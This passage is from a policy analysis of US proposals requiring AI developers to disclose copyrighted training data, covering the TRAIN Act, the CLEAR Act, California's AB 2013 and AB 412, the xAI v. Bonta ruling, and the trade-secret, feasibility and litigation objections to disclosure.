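The administration became less neutral on September 1, when the Justice Department filed its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) in the consolidated OpenAI litigation in New York. It urged the court to hold that training language models on copyrighted written works is fair use. According to IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026), the department argued that the opposite result would distort copyright law, suppress innovation and weaken national security. It also criticized how the judge in *Kadrey*, a case against Meta, had assessed harm to the market for the original works in an earlier ruling.

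The filing appears to be the federal government's first in the AI training cases, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026). The court does not have to follow it. The filing is technically consistent with the March framework, since the judge will still decide. But the Alliance had welcomed the White House's plan to leave the question to the courts, and six months later the government argued for the other side in court. The Alliance filed its own brief against OpenAI's defense on October 29.

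If the court agreed with the Justice Department, disclosure would be less useful to copyright owners. A novelist who used a TRAIN Act subpoena to confirm that a developer had trained on her book might have no claim unless she could also show, for example, that the developer had taken the book from a pirate site. Companies might also disclose more willingly, because fear of being sued for training is one of the main reasons for secrecy.

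### How far the bills got

H.R. 7913 died in committee when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025. The first TRAIN Act lapsed at the same time, less than six weeks after Welch had introduced it. Welch reintroduced it as S. 2455 in July 2025. Its four sponsors, two from each party, all sat on the Senate Judiciary Committee.

Welch first introduced the TRAIN Act in the Senate 14 months before its introduction in the House, and for about six of those months the Senate had no TRAIN Act before it. *AI transparency bill TRAIN Act introduced in US House* (Robertson, 2026) called the House introduction a milestone, but incorrectly said the bill had "languished in the Senate for nearly two years".

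The House bill has moved slowly too. The *TRAIN Act* page on Policy Soup, a legislative tracker, shows that the House referred H.R. 7209 to its Judiciary Committee. The *TRAIN Act* page on PRIA, another tracker, lists three cosponsors and no recorded votes. Moran signed on at the start, Laurel Lee in March and Greg Casar in July. Counting Dean, the bill has two Democratic and two Republican backers in a chamber of 435 members.

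The committee has often worked on copyright issues other than disclosure. On June 30, 2026, its intellectual property subcommittee held a hearing on whether copyright law had kept up with the internet. According to Legis1's *House Committee Weighs Copyright, AI and Anti-Piracy Web Reforms* (2026), the discussion centered on online piracy and unauthorized digital replicas, which imitate a real person's voice or appearance. The Alliance also wants action on piracy, which competes with disclosure for the committee's time.

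Federal AI copyright policy was still unsettled by late November, and Giella (2026), in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*, looked to the next Congress to deal with it. S. 2455, H.R. 7209 and the CLEAR Act will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it passes them first.

Sponsors can reintroduce the bills, but each would get a new number and have to go back through committee, and cosponsors would have to sign on again. Outside groups would also need to read the new text before repeating an endorsement, since sponsors can change a bill a great deal between versions, as Schiff did when he dropped unregistered works from his.

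## Objections to mandatory disclosure and the replies

Sponsors who reintroduce these bills in 2027 will face objections that technology groups have been making since 2024. The groups want lawmakers to wait for the courts, and they warn that disclosure would expose trade secrets. They also say nobody can list the works in a dataset scraped from the web, and that requiring developers to try would mostly produce lawsuits.

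Much of this opposition concerns two California measures. AB 2013, a law in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. AB 412, a bill, would require far more detail. Crowell & Moring's *California's New AI Bill To Require Copyright Disclosure of Training Data* (2025) describes the version introduced that February, which would have required developers to tell copyright owners which of their works they had used and to answer any owner's request within seven days. The Assembly passed the bill, which the Open Markets Institute applauded, but it stalled in July 2025 and lawmakers took it up again in 2026.

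### Waiting for the courts

Chamber of Progress, a center-left coalition with corporate partners in the technology industry, criticized the first TRAIN Act when Welch introduced it in November 2024. In *TRAIN Act Could Derail AI Innovation* (2024), its copyright policy director, Adam Eisgrau, said that dozens of courts were weighing whether training is fair use. Developers need no permission for fair use, and Eisgrau saw no need for new rules on "what may prove perfectly legal conduct".

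Three copyright scholars, Matthew Sag, Pamela Samuelson and Christopher Sprigman, have strengthened this argument. According to the law professor Rita Matulionyte's summary in *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency* (2026), they argue that the law should require a company to disclose information only to someone with a legitimate interest in it. A copyright owner whose permission the company never needed has no such interest. Matulionyte accepts that the copyright case for disclosure fails if courts or lawmakers decide that training needs no authorization, but she doesn't think they are moving toward that conclusion. She cites two 2025 rulings. One treated Anthropic's copying of books from pirate sites as infringement, and the other indicated that authors suing Meta might have won with better evidence of harm to their market.

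Those rulings suggest that whether AI training is fair use will vary from case to case, depending on where the copy came from and how the model affects sales. A copyright owner needs facts about her own case to know whether the copying was fair, so waiting for the courts could mean waiting indefinitely.

Requiring disclosure does not decide whether training is fair use. According to ARL's *US Copyright Register Perlmutter Addresses Law and Policy Issues During Oversight Hearing* (2026), Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that it was potentially premature to amend the fair use section of the Copyright Act. But she also called it a "critically important goal" for owners to know when developers train on their works, and described the TRAIN Act as a creative alternative to other disclosure models. Under that act, a developer that fails to disclose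 is presumed to have copied the work, but it can still argue fair use. Chamber of Progress's objection is stronger against the CLEAR Act, under which a judge could order a developer to stop using a work until it files a notice, even if the use is fair.

Waiting also allows evidence to disappear. Matulionyte quotes Martin Kretschmer and colleagues, who wrote that legal departments tell commercial developers to "mine everything and then destroy the training material". Buick (2025), in *Copyright and AI training data*, cites a *Washington Post* report that many companies keep no internal records of their training data for fear of creating evidence against themselves. Congress could answer Eisgrau by requiring developers to preserve their records now and disclose them only after the appeals courts have ruled, but none of the main bills does this.

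OpenAI has argued that the market is already dealing with the problem. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025) reported that Mark Gray, the company's copyright policy counsel, told a California legislative panel not to require disclosure to copyright holders. Gray said AI companies were working more with copyright holders and gave OpenAI's contract with the Associated Press as an example. His point is reasonable for large news organizations, but AI companies are unlikely to approach a freelance illustrator for a similar contract.

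### Trade secrets

In a 2024 essay, the Copyright Alliance dismisses the trade secret objection as "a smoke screen". It concedes that a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, could be a trade secret, but says copyright owners want to know only which unlicensed works a developer used. The Alliance argues that most of those works came from the open web, where anyone can see them, so "there is no trade secret protection in the collection of these works". It adds that scraping is a well-known method and that many companies use the same sources, such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages.

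It is a mistake to conclude from the works being public that the collection cannot be a trade secret. Under US law, a selection or combination of public items can be a trade secret if the combination is not generally known, is valuable for that reason, and its holder takes reasonable care to keep it secret. For example, a wholesaler's list of its best customers can qualify even though every shop on the list is publicly known. The dictionary definition that the Alliance quotes in the same essay includes the word "compilation".

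The Alliance's argument is stronger for a developer that scraped everything it could reach, since that developer would have little selection to protect. But developers have been selective for years. Buick notes that OpenAI trained GPT-3, announced in 2020, on a refined version of Common Crawl as well as a smaller set of higher-quality web text, two collections of books and English Wikipedia.

The Alliance also wrote, without giving a source, that most developers do not see their choice of training material as a competitive advantage, but at least some developers say they do. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued in December 2025 to block AB 2013. It argued in its complaint that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). According to the law firm Goodwin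 (2026), xAI reasons that good and unusual data makes a better model, so developers spend heavily on finding it. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said in 2023 that details of the company's training data would help others replicate its models.

Companies have an obvious motive to claim that their training data is a trade secret, and Matulionyte thinks the motive matters legally. A trade secret must have economic value because competitors don't know it, so information whose secrecy only keeps a company out of court or the newspapers would not qualify. She sees good reasons to protect a carefully curated dataset, but doubts that a developer loses anything by admitting that it used a public one its rivals can already download. This seems right, though a developer can have reason to hide the same list from both rivals and plaintiffs. If it has a real commercial reason for secrecy,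 it would not lose protection just because it also feared being sued.

### The ruling on California's law

A federal judge considered the trade secret argument in xAI's challenge to AB 2013. The law requires developers to disclose information on 12 topics, including the sources or owners of their datasets, whether the datasets contain copyrighted material, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and how it cleaned the data. It applies to models released since 2022. xAI said the law would take its trade secrets without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids, and compel it to speak, which the First Amendment restricts.

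Judge Jesus Bernal refused on March 4, 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued. PPC Land (2026) reported that Bernal accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found xAI's claims too abstract. The company had argued that differences between developers' datasets matter competitively, but had not said that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals".

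The ruling therefore gives the Alliance limited support. It shows that a developer must identify a particular secret, not just assert that one exists. It does not support the claim that a collection of public works can never be a trade secret, and xAI may still produce better evidence.

xAI came closer on free speech, where the judge saw a "distinct possibility" that it would win. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, which the government can regulate more easily, because they help people choose between AI products. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief in which the institute, a free speech group at Columbia University, also supported a relaxed standard for the law. A federal notice law might not fit this reasoning as well. The CLEAR Act is meant mainly to help copyright owners, who need the information whether or not they ever buy the product. On the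 other hand, developers would file their notices with a government agency, and Bernal distinguished reports to the government from statements that a company must make directly to the public.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on November 18, 2026. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where California's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by November 28, and developers still have to comply with AB 2013.

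A legal commentary on Mondaq points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have published their summaries without apparent difficulty, which makes xAI's fears look exaggerated. But they could comply easily partly because the summaries reveal so little. Popular AI found that OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad categories such as public material, data from partners, information from users and synthetic data, from which neither a rival nor a novelist would learn much. A list of individual works would be more useful to both, so the companies' compliance with AB 2013 is weak evidence of whether the CLEAR Act would expose real secrets.

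The trade secret objection is weakest against the TRAIN Act, which lets copyright owners ask only about their own works and requires them to keep the answers confidential. A rival could still learn something if it owned enough copyrights. Getty, for example, develops its own image models and could find out which of its many pictures another company had chosen for training. Getty would have to swear that it wanted the records only to protect its rights, but its employees would still know what the records showed.

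### Whether anyone can list the works

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2025), called California's AB 412 "an impossible requirement". Because copyright does not depend on registration, no central database lists the owner of every work. A developer that scrapes a recipe blog may not be able to tell whether the blogger took the photographs, hired a photographer or copied them from another site. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also opposed the bill. Its writer Joe Mullin argued in the Techdirt article *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) that the bill requires information that often does not exist.

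The Copyright Alliance told the Copyright Office in 2023 that keeping records would be neither difficult nor expensive. Legal scholarship supports that claim only for records of datasets. Matulionyte found that publishing a dataset, or naming a public one, costs little, but that identifying the owner and license of every item in it is much harder. Common Crawl records the web address, the time of the scrape and the raw page, but is unlikely to identify the author or the work's title. Companies also lose labels when they merge datasets into larger ones. The Data Provenance Initiative, a project to restore accurate information about sources and licenses, needed so much human labor that its approach is hard to scale up.

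Checking a million works at one minute each would take one person about eight years of full-time work, and a large model may be trained on many millions. Software could do much of this checking. A language model can read the byline on a news article, and the companies objecting to the cost sell language models. However, software can't recover a name that never appeared on the page.

The objection is strongest against H.R. 7913, which covered every copyrighted work. The CLEAR Act covers only registered works, for which a central database exists, so CCIA's point about AB 412 does not directly apply. The developer would still have to match its data to the registry. That may be manageable for a novel with a title and an author, but it could be close to impossible for an untitled photograph registered in a batch of 750.

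Under the TRAIN Act, the copyright owner identifies herself and her work, and the developer only has to search for it. There is good evidence that such searches are feasible. Matulionyte mentions a website that lets artists search the LAION image datasets, and a tool from *The Atlantic* that lets authors look for their books in LibGen, a pirate library. If a magazine can build such a tool, a large AI company can presumably build one for its own data, provided that it kept the data. Some developers never held the data, because in federated learning a model trains on data that stays with other organizations and the developer receives only the result.

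Cost matters more for small developers. Mullin made this argument about AB 412 in *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out* (2025), and CCIA said the state bill would entrench the largest companies. CCIA represents large companies, so this claim deserves some suspicion, but Buick independently concluded that verifying even the title and author of each item could drive out smaller developers and concentrate the market. A bill could reduce this problem by setting lighter duties for small companies.

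The Association of Research Libraries said in May 2026 that it had not explicitly opposed the TRAIN Act but had explained why other disclosure bills were "unworkable and undesirable for libraries". A requirement that dataset creators give notice, as in H.R. 7913, could plausibly apply to a university library that releases its scanned collections for research.

### What Europe asks for instead

The European Union has avoided the problem of listing works by asking for less detail. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". The Alliance's essay describes this as a summary of the copyrighted works, which makes the duty sound more specific than it is. Under the Act, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". A provider could list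 the main datasets and databases it used and describe its other sources in a few paragraphs.

H.R. 7913 and the CLEAR Act both use the EU's phrase "sufficiently detailed summary", but they apply it to copyrighted works, while the EU applies it to training content in general. If the Register of Copyrights read the phrase as the EU does, compliance would be cheap, but few owners would learn whether a developer had used their work. The CLEAR Act's reference to "each copyrighted work" makes that reading difficult, but it would also make compliance more expensive.

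Buick doubts that the European summaries will help individual creators much. EU law lets companies mine copyrighted works unless the owner opts out, and the summaries exist largely to help owners enforce that choice, but he considers the opt-out badly flawed. The summaries required by California's AB 2013 also have limits for creators. Popular AI concluded that an illustrator might get the name of a source and a range of collection dates from one, but not a searchable list of works.

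Given the evidence on cost, the Alliance faces a choice it has not really acknowledged. Dataset summaries are cheap but give most owners very little information, while the searchable record of individual works that the Alliance asked for in 2023 would cost much more. The TRAIN Act would avoid most of that expense by having developers search only when somebody asks.

### Lawsuits, and answers that lead nowhere

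CCIA also warned that AB 412 would expose companies to "endless lawsuits". The penalties in the original state bill made this a fair concern. A copyright owner could have sued for the greater of her actual losses or $1,000 per violation, and each day after the seven-day deadline would have been a new violation. A company that answered 100 illustrators 30 days late could have owed $3 million, more than the CLEAR Act's cap for a whole year.

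The TRAIN Act has no such damages, but JD Supra's *Prompting Protection* predicts that it too would probably increase litigation or demands for evidence before litigation. Some of that increase would be intended, since disclosure is meant to let authors find out that a company illegally copied their books and sue. The objection is stronger for a company that trained lawfully, since it would have to pay for its defense even if it won.

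Abusive subpoenas are a separate risk. Requests would be cheap to make and possibly expensive to answer, and a law firm could send thousands on behalf of its clients. The bill's sponsors can reply that it requires a sworn declaration, limits requests to the owner's own works and provides sanctions for bad faith. These safeguards would deter someone who invents a claim, but almost anyone who has published online could sincerely believe that a large model was trained on her work. Requiring her to state a reason for the belief, such as a suspicious output or a site known to be in a dataset, would help, but it would also exclude some owners whose works developers did use.

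Other critics think the TRAIN Act would achieve too little. In *Knowing Is (Only) Half the Battle*, the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory called the bill's teeth "quite dull", because a developer that ignores a subpoena faces only a presumption that it copied the work. This overlooks that a court could also hold the developer in contempt. The firm's main, more serious point is that an artist who proves that a company trained on her work may still have no right to be paid or even asked for permission.

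The firm goes further and argues that training on a work is evidence only of access to it, not of copying. That is harder to accept, since Buick explains that in most cases developers must reproduce the training data at least once during training. Disclosure could therefore prove more than access, but Buick concludes more broadly that transparency helps owners enforce only the rights the law already gives them.

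If the courts decide that training on lawfully acquired copies is fair use, the most valuable thing developers could still disclose will be where they got their copies. The Alliance's 2023 list covers this but the text of the bills does not, so the Alliance's proposal would be more useful on this point.

Disclosure could also help copyright owners who don't want to sue. Matulionyte notes that discovery is useless to someone who wants to negotiate a license, because it requires a lawsuit first. A publisher that knew a company had used its back catalog could open talks with a specific request. The publisher's bargaining position would still depend on fair use, since a company confident of winning in court has little reason to pay for works it has already used.
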